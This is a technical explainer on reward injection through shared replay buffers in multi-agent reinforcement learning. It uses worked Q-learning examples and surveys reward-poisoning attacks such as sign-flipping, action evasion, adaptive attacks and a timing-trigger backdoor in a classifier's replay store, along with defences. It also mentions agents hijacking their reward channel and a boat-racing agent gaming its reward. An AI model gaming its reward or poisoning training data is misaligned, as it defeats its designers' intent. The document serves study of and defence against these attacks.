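# Reward injection through shared replay buffers in multi-agent reinforcement learning

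## What is a shared replay buffer, and what counts as injecting a reward into it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. It has to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many agents store these experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. When several agents share a buffer, one wrong reward can mislead agents that never took the step it belongs to. Reward injection occurs when a wrong reward enters data that other agents will learn from, whether through an attack or a fault such as a loose wire.

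### Learning from stored transitions

A transition is one stored step of experience, made up of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Programmers usually add a flag that marks the end of an episode (one complete run), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does in its definition.

Agents that reuse old transitions mostly build on Q-learning. The learner holds a Q-value for each pair of state and action: its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. Each transition changes one Q-value by this rule:

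Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between the old estimate and the one computed from the transition, and the rule uses r in that computation without checking it.

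Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two cells, A and B, and a charging dock past B. Moving right from A takes it to B and gives a reward of 0. Moving right from B takes it to the dock, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from A takes it into a cupboard, gives a reward of 0 and also ends the episode. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with every Q-value starting at 0. On its first trip, the robot goes from A to B to the dock. The step out of A has a TD error of 0, so Q(A, right) stays at 0. The step out of B has a TD error of 1, so Q(B, right) rises to 0.5. After this trip, the robot still has equal Q-values for right and left at A, even though it has reached the dock.

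Replay corrects this without a second trip. The learner draws the transition (A, right, 0, B) from its buffer, computes a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and raises Q(A, right) to 0.225.

Lin described experience replay in 1992, arguing that discarding experiences after one use is wasteful because some are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are harmful to repeat. Replay also helps deep Q-networks (DQNs), which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network. Neural networks learn badly from long runs of similar consecutive steps, and drawing steps at random from a buffer breaks up those runs.

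Lin also saw that replay can mislead a learner. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty the other 20%. A learner that repeatedly replays one lucky instance will learn to treat the action as harmless. Every record in this example is accurate, but replay would amplify a false record in the same way.

### Why agents share experience, and how

Agents usually share experience to learn faster. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared cooperating learners with independent ones on a grid where hunters chase randomly moving prey. When one hunter caught its prey, it sent the whole episode to the other hunter, which replayed it to update its policy. The pair learned faster than hunters who learned alone, but ended up no better. In the corridor, a second robot that has only tried the cupboard could learn about the dock without going there.

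The simplest arrangement is a single shared buffer. *Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2022) describes a version in which several agents explore the same environment and write to the same buffer, and each trains on batches that may mix its own transitions with those of the others. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a shared buffer of 100,000 transitions and samples 64 at a time. Each observation in that buffer includes a tag identifying the agent, which is meant to let agents that run the same network develop different roles, not to provide security.

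Agents can also keep private buffers and copy selected transitions into each other's, which is called relay. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) uses relay in its SUPER algorithm. Each agent relays the few transitions with the largest TD errors, and the receivers add them directly to their own buffers.

Whether relay helps depends on which transitions the agents send. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had two DQN agents learn to balance a pole on a moving cart, each in its own copy of the task. After every episode, each agent sent the other up to 128 transitions. Lone agents and agents that exchanged randomly chosen transitions both needed 318 episodes on average to master the task. When each agent asked for transitions from regions it had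 seldom visited, the average fell to 154. When transitions were chosen by TD error alone, the average rose to 460, compared with 300 for a lone agent that also used prioritised replay (drawing transitions with large TD errors more often), and 26 of 100 runs failed to master the task within 1,000 episodes. Souza and colleagues suspect that new transitions kept arriving with top priority, so the buffer discarded older ones before the agents could replay them. This is one small task, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues later got good results from TD-error selection on harder ones. All the rewards in the pole experiment were true, so the harm came entirely from the choice of transitions.

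At larger scale, many actors can feed one learner. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, ran 360 actors on Atari games, each with its own copy of the game. Their system, Ape-X, sends about 12,500 transitions a second to a shared memory that holds roughly 2 million. A single learner trains on samples from that memory, and the actors fetch its latest network every few seconds. At those rates, a false reward would leave the memory in under three minutes, but whatever the learner had learned from it would reach all 360 actors.

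Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did without a buffer. Their agents learn on-policy, which normally means that each update uses only fresh experience from the agent's current policy. Experience from another agent comes from a different policy, so the receiver i multiplies each step borrowed from agent k by an importance weight:

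π_i(a | o) / π_k(a | o)

The importance weight is the probability that the receiver would take action a on seeing observation o, divided by the probability that the sender would. Sharing experience this way cut the training steps needed by up to 70%. The weight corrects for the difference in the agents' behaviour but not for errors in the reward, which enters the receiver's update exactly as the sender recorded it. Most weights in the experiments fell between 0.5 and 1.5, so a false reward would usually have had close to its full effect. It would have affected only one update, though, because the shared experience isn't stored for replay.

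Christianos and colleagues also tried a DQN version in which each agent draws equal numbers of transitions from every agent's buffer. Any agent may therefore draw a false reward placed in one of these buffers, much as it could from a single shared buffer.

In the last arrangement, agents share no transitions. In QD-learning, a distributed form of Q-learning, neighbouring agents send each other their Q-values, and each moves its own slightly towards those it receives. A false reward can still do damage, but only by first changing the sender's own estimate. A dishonest sender can instead make up the Q-value directly. *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (2021) proves that a single such agent can stop the others from learning the optimal values under the standard algorithm.

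### When another agent's reward applies

A transition shared by another agent is useful only if the same action in the same situation would have had the same result for the receiving agent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require what they call an anonymous game, in which all agents have the same observation and action spaces and the environment responds identically to their actions. The agents may still learn to behave differently.

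Christianos and colleagues spell out the part that concerns rewards. They assume that an agent's reward depends only on its own action, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. They also assume symmetry: if two agents swap places, their rewards swap too and the environment evolves in the same way. Let f be the function that swaps the agents' places in a state, and let R₁ and R₂ be their reward functions. It follows that

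R₁(f(s), a, f(s′)) = R₂(s, a, s′)

Agent 1 would then earn the same reward as agent 2 for taking the same action in agent 2's position, so it can train on agent 2's reward unchanged. The first assumption is an idealisation. In the paper's opening example, two agents earn a reward only if they reach a goal at the same moment.

Some tasks do not meet the condition at all. In *DIFFER* (2023), the team receives one common reward and nobody knows what each agent contributed, so the usual methods store joint transitions that cover all the agents. A false reward in one of these transitions therefore goes into the training of the whole team. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, study the opposite case, in which each agent has its own private costs and the goal is to minimise the average of those costs. One agent's cost cannot stand in for another's,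 so the agents exchange Q-values.

So a reward that is correct for the sender can be wrong for the receiver. If the second robot's dock were to the left, the first robot's transitions would mislead it even if they were recorded accurately. The mistake would be in choosing which robots share data, and changing the record would not fix it.

### Where a false reward can enter

A false reward is a stored reward that differs from what the environment's true reward function would have given. Suppose the second robot turns left from A, enters the cupboard and earns 0, but the shared buffer records a reward of 1 for that step. Drawing this record once raises the first robot's Q(A, left) from 0 to 0.5, above its 0.225 for going right, even though that robot has never seen the cupboard. Where rewards are partly random, a stored reward is false if it differs from the one the environment issued for that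 step, and it may still look ordinary.

There are four places where that 1 could have come from.

The reward sensor, or the environment behind it, is the earliest place to inject a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes this case with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in a state into the reward the agent observes. In the corridor, C would turn 0 into 1 in the cupboard and leave every other reward alone. An attacker needs control of the sensor, the program that computes the reward, or whatever part of the world that program reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the buffer, because the agent will record the reward it received. A bug in the scoring program has the same effect, as does a sensor that short-circuits, like that of the paper's imagined household robot, which gets maximum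 reward by standing in the shower. If every agent runs the same faulty scoring program, their records will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the fault.

To inject a reward through the agent that writes the record, an attacker must control that agent or the software that composes its records. Researchers call such a participant a Byzantine agent, meaning one that may send arbitrary data, through malice or malfunction. It has the most freedom of any source of injection because it can invent the entire transition, including a visit to a state it never reached. Under relay it can also send different versions to different agents, whereas with a single shared buffer all agents read the same copy. In Ape-X, the actors also compute the initial priorities of their own transitions. A small bug can corrupt rewards by accident too. An Ape-X actor has to store each new reward with the previous state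 and action, and an off-by-one error in that code would attach every reward to the wrong action.

A record can also change in the channel between the writer and the buffer. To change it there, an attacker needs control of a link and a way to alter messages unnoticed, but doesn't need to compromise any agent. Lee and Panagou's threat model consists entirely of attacks on links. The attacker can alter or drop messages on up to F links at a time, and an agent accepts a neighbour's Q-value only after receiving at least 3F + 1 matching copies. Ape-X actors send transitions in batches of 50, possibly from another data centre, so tampering with one message could change 50 rewards. Transmission errors can also corrupt a value, as can software versions that order the fields differently.

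Lost messages leave the learner with less data, which is a milder fault than pushing its estimates in a particular direction, as a false record does. When *Hybrid Belief Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Coordinated Spatial Exploration* (2026) tested buffers that randomly missed up to 80% of transitions, performance declined gradually and learning mainly slowed down.

Finally, someone with write access to the buffer can alter rewards that honest agents recorded correctly, and can choose which ones and when. In a shared buffer, any learner can sample the altered rewards. In SUPER, agents relay transitions as they collect them, so a later edit to a private buffer affects only its owner. In the scheme of Souza and colleagues, senders choose from the transitions they have stored, so altered rewards can reach other agents. Failing memory or a maintenance script that rescales the rewards twice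 could also alter stored rewards by accident.

### What reward injection is not

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on reinforcement learning by what they disturb (the state, the action, the reward or the model) and finds that most target the state rather than the reward. An attacker who perturbs a trained agent's observations makes it choose a bad action immediately, with no learning involved. State attacks overlap with reward injection when the altered observation is stored in a replay buffer, because the reward is then paired with a state that did not produce it. It seems best to keep the term "reward injection" for cases where the reward value itself is wrong.

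Poisoned model updates can corrupt learning without changing the stored experience. In federated Q-learning, each agent keeps its transitions private and sends a server only a statistical summary, which a dishonest agent can falsify. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) shows that the server can cope by combining the summaries with a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values. With N agents, T samples each and a corrupt fraction ε below one half, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(NT) + ε/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how often agents visit the rarest state and action. The error added by corrupt agents therefore also shrinks as the honest agents gather more data. The method requires one summary per agent, so a learner that draws from a pooled buffer can't use it unless each record identifies the agent that wrote it.

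Accurate records can also impair learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that replay is riskier with several agents than with one, because old transitions come from old combinations of policies, and it suggests storing a policy version with each transition. According to *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent's exploration disturbs its neighbours' environment, and a shared buffer carries the disturbance into every agent's training. Neither problem involves an attack or a false reward, so anyone who blames poor learning on injected rewards has to rule out both first.

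Rewards that the designers specified badly are the hardest to classify. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. They class this as reward corruption, together with broken sensors and agents that hijack their own reward channel, because in each case the reward the agent observes departs from what the designers wanted. A hijacked channel puts false rewards into a shared buffer, but the boat's rewards are recorded accurately because the game really awards those points. Rerunning a sound copy of the environment would expose the false 1 in the cupboard, but it would give the boat the same score as before. Checking the buffer therefore won't reveal the boat's problem, which lies in the reward function.

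## What does one false reward do to a single learner?

How much a false reward harms a single learner depends mainly on the reward's size, how often the learner replays it, and how many true records of the same action the buffer holds.

### Two actions and one bad record

Suppose a task has a single state and two actions, A and B, and either action ends the episode. A truly pays 1 and B truly pays 0. The learner already has the correct Q-values, its learning rate is 0.1, and its buffer contains one record in which B paid 10. There is no next state to take into account, so each replay of that record moves Q(B) a tenth of the way from its current value towards 10. The remaining gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each time, and after k replays

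Q(B) = 10(1 − 0.9^k)

This gives B a Q-value of 1 after one replay, 1.9 after two and 5.7 after eight. B's Q-value equals A's after the first replay and exceeds it after the second. From then on, a learner that picks the action with the highest Q-value will choose B.

That calculation leaves out true records of B, which pull Q(B) back towards 0. If a fraction p of the stored records for B are false, the average reward across all of B's records is 10p, and Q(B) settles near that value. B therefore has the higher estimated value when p exceeds 0.1.

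*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of security in deep reinforcement learning, listed the replay buffer among the parts of an agent that an attacker might target. It distinguished inserting made-up records from modifying real ones, which matters when records are scarce. If the buffer holds nine true records of B, inserting a false one makes p equal to 1/10, and B only ties with A. Altering one of the nine also removes a true record, so p equals 1/9 and B wins with a value of about 1.11.

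A larger false reward can mislead the learner with a smaller share of the records. If the false reward is R, the learner prefers B when p exceeds 1/R, so a false reward of 1,000 needs to appear in only slightly more than one record in a thousand. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove more generally that if each reward is false with probability ε, Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values for a different task, whose rewards are weighted averages of the true and false ones.

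They also show that the resulting error has no upper limit. In their example, one action pays d and the other pays −d. With probability ε, the attacker replaces these rewards with −C and C, where

C = ((2 − ε)d + κ) / ε

and κ is any positive number. The learner ends up preferring the worse action, and its Q-values are wrong by 2d + κ. With d and κ both equal to 1 and one reward in a hundred false, C is 299 and the error is 3. Their learner receives fresh samples for every state and action at each step instead of using a buffer, but uniform replay averages rewards in much the same way.

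The convergence proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. With a fixed rate of 0.1, Q(B) keeps moving, and even a rare false record can briefly reverse the ranking. Suppose one in twenty of B's records is false and Q(B) stands at its average of 0.5. Drawing the false record raises Q(B) to 1.45, and the learner then prefers B until four draws of true records bring Q(B) below 1.

### How often the learner replays a record

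Let the buffer hold N records and discard the oldest whenever a new one arrives. The learner makes u updates per stored step, and each update draws b records uniformly at random. On average, one update draws any given record b/N times. The record stays in the buffer while N newer steps arrive, during which the learner makes uN updates. The expected number of replays is therefore

uN × b/N = ub

The size of the buffer doesn't affect how many times a record is replayed on average, because a record in a larger buffer is less likely to be drawn in each update but stays there for longer. A DQN commonly uses batches of 32 and makes one update for every four stored steps, so it replays each record 32 × 1/4 = 8 times on average. The number varies from record to record, but only about 0.3% of records are replayed fewer than two times.

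Records that arrive while the buffer is still filling are replayed more times, because the learner is sampling from fewer records. If the buffer holds t records when a new one arrives, the expected number of replays is about ub(ln(N/t) + t/N). A record that arrives when the buffer is 1% full is replayed about 37 times on average, provided the learner has already started training. A fault in the first minutes of a run can therefore do more damage than the same fault later.

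Uniform replay, unlike prioritised replay, repeats true and false records equally often, so it leaves p unchanged. But it increases the effect of a single event by repeating it. A learner that used each step once would raise Q(B) only to 1, which is not enough to overtake A.

The learner can correct the mistake by taking B and receiving the true reward of 0, but this can take a while. Suppose the buffer holds a million records, none of them a true record of B, and Q(B) has just reached 1.9. The learner now takes B in every episode and stores a 0 each time, but it rarely draws these new records. It must draw them seven times to bring Q(B) below 1. With the usual DQN settings, it will have taken B about 1,300 times by then.

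A falsely low reward can be harder to correct. If one record lists −10 for A, a single replay takes Q(A) from 1 to −0.1, and the learner switches to B. It then collects new evidence about A only when it explores at random. The true records of A already in the buffer keep A ahead of B as long as fewer than one in eleven of A's records are false, but the buffer will eventually discard those true records.

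### How the error reaches earlier states

Now suppose that three steps, each with a true reward of 0, lead to the choice between A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. If every record of B is false, Q(B) settles at 10. The value of the last step before the choice then settles at 0.9 × 10 = 9, the step before it at 8.1 and the earliest at 7.29. The correct values are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, because A's reward of 1 is the best the learner can really get.

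The records of the earlier steps are all true, but the learner combines their rewards with an inflated estimate of what follows, and so carries the error backwards. Deleting the false record would therefore not undo the damage. The learner would first have to correct Q(B) from true records and then replay the earlier steps with the corrected value.

The error can also change decisions made far from B. Suppose the learner reaches a fork where one branch leads to the false reward of 10 and the other immediately gives a true reward of 5. The learner will choose the false reward if it comes at most six steps later, since 10 × 0.9⁶ is 5.31. At seven steps, the false reward's discounted value falls to 4.78 and the learner chooses correctly.

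Only the highest Q-value in a state counts towards the value of the step before it, which limits how far some errors spread. If Q(B) stays below 1, A remains the best action and the earlier steps keep their correct values. If a false −10 pulls Q(A) below 0 instead, the learner can still take B for 0, so the value of the state falls only from 1 to 0. Falsely high rewards can therefore distort the values of earlier states more than falsely low ones.

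### What neural networks change

In a table, an update to one Q-value leaves all the others alone. A neural network computes every Q-value from the same parameters, so an update for one state also affects similar states. The effect is easiest to calculate in a linear model, where Q(s, a) is the product of a feature vector φ(s, a) and a weight vector w. If δ is the TD error, replaying a transition from (s, a) changes the Q-value of another pair (s′, a′) by

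α δ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′)

In a table, the dot product for two different pairs is zero. Suppose instead that B's feature vectors in two neighbouring states have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. The first replay of the false 10 raises Q(B) by 1 in the state where it was recorded and by 0.8 in the neighbouring state, although no record from the neighbouring state is false. In a deep network, the gradients of the Q-values replace the feature vectors, and the calculation holds approximately for small updates.

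True records spread their influence in the same way, so more of them offset a false reward in a well-explored region than in a rarely visited one. The fraction p then depends on records from the surrounding states as well as those of the exact state and action.

A standard DQN computes the value of the next state with a separate copy of the network, which it refreshes only at intervals. This slows an error's spread to earlier states to roughly one step per refresh. As Behzadan and Munir note, a DQN also keeps rewards between −1 and 1. If the learner applies this limit when it trains, a false 10 becomes 1, and B can no longer overtake A in the two-action example. If the agent applies the limit only before storing a record, someone who edits the buffer later can bypass it. The limit also helps less when true rewards are small. If A's true reward were 0.05, a false 1 would still let B overtake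 A once p exceeded 0.05.

### Attacks with a limited number of changes

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) tested an attack of this kind on a double DQN, which uses separate networks to choose and evaluate actions. The agent used prioritised replay and defended an emulated computer network of 32 machines, three of them already compromised. Without an attack, it learned to isolate four machines and so keep 21 safe. Whenever the agent drew a batch, the attacker flipped the sign of the rewards for which this would most increase the training loss. The attacker could alter between one and five experiences per training iteration and no more than 5% of all the agent's experiences.

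The attack raised the loss and delayed learning, but the agent still learned the optimal actions. Han and colleagues say the delay could be significant. Flipping the sign of a fraction p of the rewards multiplies their average by 1 − 2p. If the attacker spread the flips evenly, a 5% share would shrink every average reward to 0.9 of its true value and leave the ranking of policies unchanged, which may help explain why the agent still learned the optimal actions. The attacker in this experiment chose which rewards to flip, but aimed to increase the loss, and a learner can make large prediction errors without coming to prefer a particular wrong action.

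The same paper reports a far more damaging attack that falsified states. When the attacker falsified the observed status of two machines in every experience, the agent kept only 3.3 machines safe on average. That attacker had a much larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show that false rewards are less dangerous than false states.

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why flipping the sign of every reward wastes a limited attack budget. Flipping makes the worst policy look like the best one, but the attacker has to continue at every step of training, even after the learner has adopted that policy, because the true rewards would reveal how bad it is.

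Their "action evasion" attack avoids this drawback. The attacker picks an arbitrary policy in advance and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner's action is close to the one that policy would take. The learner soon avoids those actions, so the attacker rarely has to intervene after that. The false −10 for A traps the learner in the same way. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm or how the environment behaves.

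Xu and colleagues compared these attacks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using TD3, a learner with a replay buffer. Each attacker could corrupt 1% of the 600,000 training steps. The learner's best policy scored 3,502 without an attack, 3,482 when the attacker changed rewards at random steps, 3,157 under sign-flipping, and 159 under action evasion. Action evasion may have lowered the score more than sign-flipping partly because it made larger changes, subtracting 25 at a time in a task where the average reward per step ranges from 0 to about 4. But the random attack also used changes of 25 and had almost no effect, so the choice of steps mattered too.

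The attacks failed in some cases, including a lunar-landing task with one type of DQN. An attack budget of 1% of the training steps still means 6,000 false rewards. In the Hopper experiments, action evasion with half that budget reduced the TD3 learner's score only to 2,845.

### When poisoning is cheap and when it is not

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) let an attacker alter every reward that a Q-learner receives, but by no more than Δ each time. They prove that each Q-value eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value. This bound is the sum of the possible errors from the current and later steps, Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, and equals 10Δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the correct Q-value of the best action in every state exceeds that of the second-best action by more than twice this bound, the learner will end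 up with the right policy whatever the attacker does.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limits with a chain of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and the attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. An attack with Δ below 0.0069 cannot succeed. Above 0.132, an attacker who fixes the false rewards in advance can always succeed. Attacks with a Δ of 0.1 also worked in their experiments, so exceeding the second threshold is not always necessary.

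An attacker who can read the learner's Q-values and adjust the false rewards to match may succeed much sooner than one who fixes the rewards in advance. With adaptive rewards and a Δ of 1, the learner did not follow the attacker's target policy for about 30 of 100,000 steps. With fixed rewards and a Δ of 0.2, it did not follow the target policy for about 9,430. Some of that gap comes from the larger Δ, but the attacks also scale differently. When the attacker cares about only a few states and can make large enough changes, the time an adaptive attack needs grows polynomially with the number of states. The time a fixed attack needs can grow exponentially, because the attacker has to wait for the learner to reach the right states by chance instead of steering it there. A false record in a replay buffer is closer to a fixed attack, since its reward stays the same while the learner's Q-values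 change between draws.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attacker can make a learner follow a chosen target policy in nearly every episode. The sum of all the changes to the rewards must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The test applies to linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in a set of features.

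The test searches for a false reward function that is linear in the same features and has bounded weights. This function must leave the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged, so that the attacker alters nothing once the learner complies. It must also make each of those actions better than every alternative by a margin ε, in every state that the target policy visits. An attack that needs little total tampering exists exactly when the largest achievable ε is positive. Otherwise, forcing even a standard learner with no special defences to follow the target policy requires total tampering that grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

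A variant of the two-action task shows how shared features can block an attack. Suppose the learner represents A as 1 and B as 0.5, and estimates each action's reward by multiplying its number by a single shared weight. The true rewards are 1 and 0.5. If the attacker leaves A's reward unchanged, the weight is fixed at 1 and B's estimate stays at 0.5. A false reward of 10 for B would raise the weight, but it would raise A's estimate twice as much as B's. To make B's estimate higher than A's, the attacker would have to drive the weight below zero and keep supplying negative rewards for B as long as the learner chose it.

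Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a model to find linear features for each. When the test predicted that a little tampering would be enough, the attacker achieved the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The same task could be vulnerable or resistant depending on the learner's features, which differed between training runs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offer no guarantee for the original, nonlinear tasks. Their theorem also covers only attacks that force one particular policy. An attacker who just wants the learner to perform badly, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, has more policies to choose from.

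A learner can also limit the damage by averaging rewards with a trimmed mean. The algorithm in Maity and Mitra's *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) does this using a history of rewards for each state and action, and rejects estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulates. With T samples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T until it reaches a floor proportional to √ε, where ε is again the probability that a reward is false. Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better if true rewards may themselves include rare, very large values. If 1% of rewards are false, √ε is 0.1, and the floor is 0.1 times a factor that depends on the task. The remaining error is therefore bounded, whereas the error of ordinary Q-learning is not.

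### A replay store with every label wrong

Replay is also common in supervised learning, where a false label acts much like a false reward. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise eight classes of network traffic, introducing two at a time. To keep it from forgetting earlier classes, they stored a sample of records from each and mixed them into later training. They simulated an attacker who could rewrite the stored labels. When the store held 1% of the training records, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053.

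The 1% is the size of the store, and the attacker changed every label in it, which corresponds to p = 1 in the two-action example. Harmless traffic made up about 77% of the data but appeared only in the first stage of training, so in later stages the classifier could learn about it only from records with wrong labels. A classifier trained without any replay scored 0.0052, almost exactly the same as the attacked one. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of the damage from one false label among a hundred true ones.

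A subtler attack in the same paper may be more worrying. The attacker gave some stored records a distinctive pattern of packet timing and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, but the classifier let through almost all attack traffic with that timing. The attack's success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements. The other three were above 100%, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to their method of counting. All the runs used a single random seed. A false reward attached to a rarely visited state could escape notice in the same way, because the learner's average score would hardly change.

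A false label is only partly comparable to a false reward. It can change the classifier's output on similar traffic, but there are no earlier states for the error to spread to. Acting on the label also gives the classifier no evidence that it is wrong, whereas a reinforcement learner gets that evidence when it takes B and receives 0.

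## Why do prioritised replay and selective sharing favour false rewards?

Uniform replay repeats true and false records equally often. Prioritised replay and selective sharing favour false records because both select for large TD errors, which false rewards usually produce. The TD error measures how much a record differs from the learner's estimate, but it can't be used to tell which of the two is wrong.

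### How prioritised replay chooses records

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced the standard version. Each record i has a priority p_i, which is the size of its TD error plus a small constant, and the learner draws it with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

The sum covers every record in the buffer. The exponent α controls how much the priorities matter, and is separate from the learning rate, which shares the symbol. When α is 0, the learner is equally likely to draw any record, and when α is 1, the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its priority. Schaul and colleagues chose 0.6 for their Atari experiments. At that value, if a false record has a TD error 100 times the usual one, the learner draws it about 16 times as often as an ordinary record, because 100^0.6 is about 15.8.

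In the earlier two-action task, B's true reward is 0, but one record lists it as 10. Suppose the buffer holds a million records, nearly all with a TD error of 0.1, and no true record of B arrives. With the usual DQN settings, uniform replay needs about 250,000 steps on average to replay the false record twice, which is enough to put B ahead of A. Prioritised replay needs about 16,000. By the time the buffer discards the record, prioritised replay has used it about 35 times and raised Q(B) to 9.7, compared with about 8 times and 5.7 under uniform replay. These figures ignore prioritised replay's correction for uneven sampling, which makes the updates smaller.

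Prioritised replay exists because rare transitions can be the most valuable ones. Schaul and colleagues show this with a task where any wrong action ends the episode and only a full run of right actions earns a reward. In the 16-state version, the buffer holds 131,070 transitions, only one of which has a reward. The learner reached the correct values in far fewer updates when it sampled by TD error than when it sampled uniformly. On Atari, prioritised replay raised a DQN's score in 41 of 49 games. But the one rewarded transition in the 16-state task looks exactly like a false one, since both show a reward where the learner expected none.

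Schaul and colleagues also tried a version that sorts the records by TD error and sets each priority to 1 divided by the record's rank. They expected it to be more robust because the size of an outlier no longer matters. If either would rank first, a false reward of a million is drawn no more often than a false reward of 10. But with their exponent of 0.7 and a million records, the learner draws the top record nearly 10,000 times as often as the median one. Under the proportional version, a record would need a TD error more than four million times the median to be drawn that often. The rank-based version could therefore be the worse choice against a single false reward of moderate size.

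The two versions performed similarly on Atari. Schaul and colleagues suspect this is because their agents clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, which removed the outliers. But if the usual error is 0.01, a clipped error of 1 is still 100 times as large.

### When the priority falls and when it stays high

The learner updates a record's priority only when it replays that record. If it has no true records of B, the priority of the record with the false reward of 10 shrinks with each replay. After 44 replays, its TD error is below 0.1 and Q(B) is above 9.9. A low priority may therefore mean that the learner has already learned a false reward, so a search for records with high current TD errors could miss the ones that have done the most damage.

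True records of B keep pulling Q(B) down, so the false record's TD error stays large and the learner keeps replaying it. With nine true records and one false one, uniform replay brings Q(B) to 1, equal to Q(A). Prioritised replay with an exponent of 0.6 and no importance-sampling correction brings it to about 2. B then overtakes A when more than about 3% of its records are false, compared with 10% under uniform replay.

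Prioritised replay can also carry an error to earlier states faster, through the same process that makes it useful when the reward is true. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) studied a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end. When the learner kept its values in a table, it first drew the rewarding step most often and then the steps just before it, so the value spread backwards faster than under uniform replay.

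With a neural network, a simplified version of prioritised replay made the value estimates worse before they improved. Panahi and colleagues suggest that the learner drew the rewarding step too often, which made the network overestimate nearby states. Those overestimates produced new TD errors, which led to more draws. Updating the separate target network less often reduced the problem. The experiment included no false rewards, but a false reward at the end of an episode could start the same cycle.

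### What the sampling correction leaves uncorrected

Uneven sampling biases the Q-values even when every reward is true, because the learner sees surprising outcomes more often than they really occur. Schaul and colleagues compensate by multiplying each update by an importance-sampling weight:

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

Here N is the number of records in the buffer. When β is 1, a record sampled 16 times as often as the average one moves the Q-value only a sixteenth as far each time, so its total influence is the same as under uniform replay. Schaul and colleagues raise β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training, arguing that the bias matters most when learning is nearly finished.

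At a β of 0.4, the update for the false record shrinks only to about a third of its full size. The learner draws the record 16 times as often as it would under uniform replay, so the record has about five times the influence. In the two-action task, B then overtakes A once about 5% of B's records are false. The correction is weakest early in training, when the buffer is still filling and the learner replays each record more often than it will later.

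Importance-sampling weights depend on how often the learner draws a record, not on whether its reward is right. Even full correction therefore only returns the learner to the result of uniform replay, in which false rewards still count towards the average.

Schaul and colleagues mention another benefit of the weights. A neural network can learn a surprising target better in many small steps than in a few large ones, because training can recompute the direction after each step. The same should hold when the target is false.

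### How SUPER selects records to relay

SUPER applies the same criterion to the choice of what to share. In each round of training, Gerstgrasser and colleagues have every agent do the following:

1. Collect a batch of transitions and store them in its own buffer.
2. Pick out the transitions with the largest TD errors and insert them directly into every other agent's buffer.
3. Draw a batch from its own buffer, which now includes what the others sent, and train on it.

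The best-performing selection rule uses a quantile. Each agent keeps a list of the TD errors of its last 1,500 transitions and has a target bandwidth, the fraction of transitions it should share. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the agent shares a new transition if that transition's TD error is at least as large as the 150th-largest on the list.

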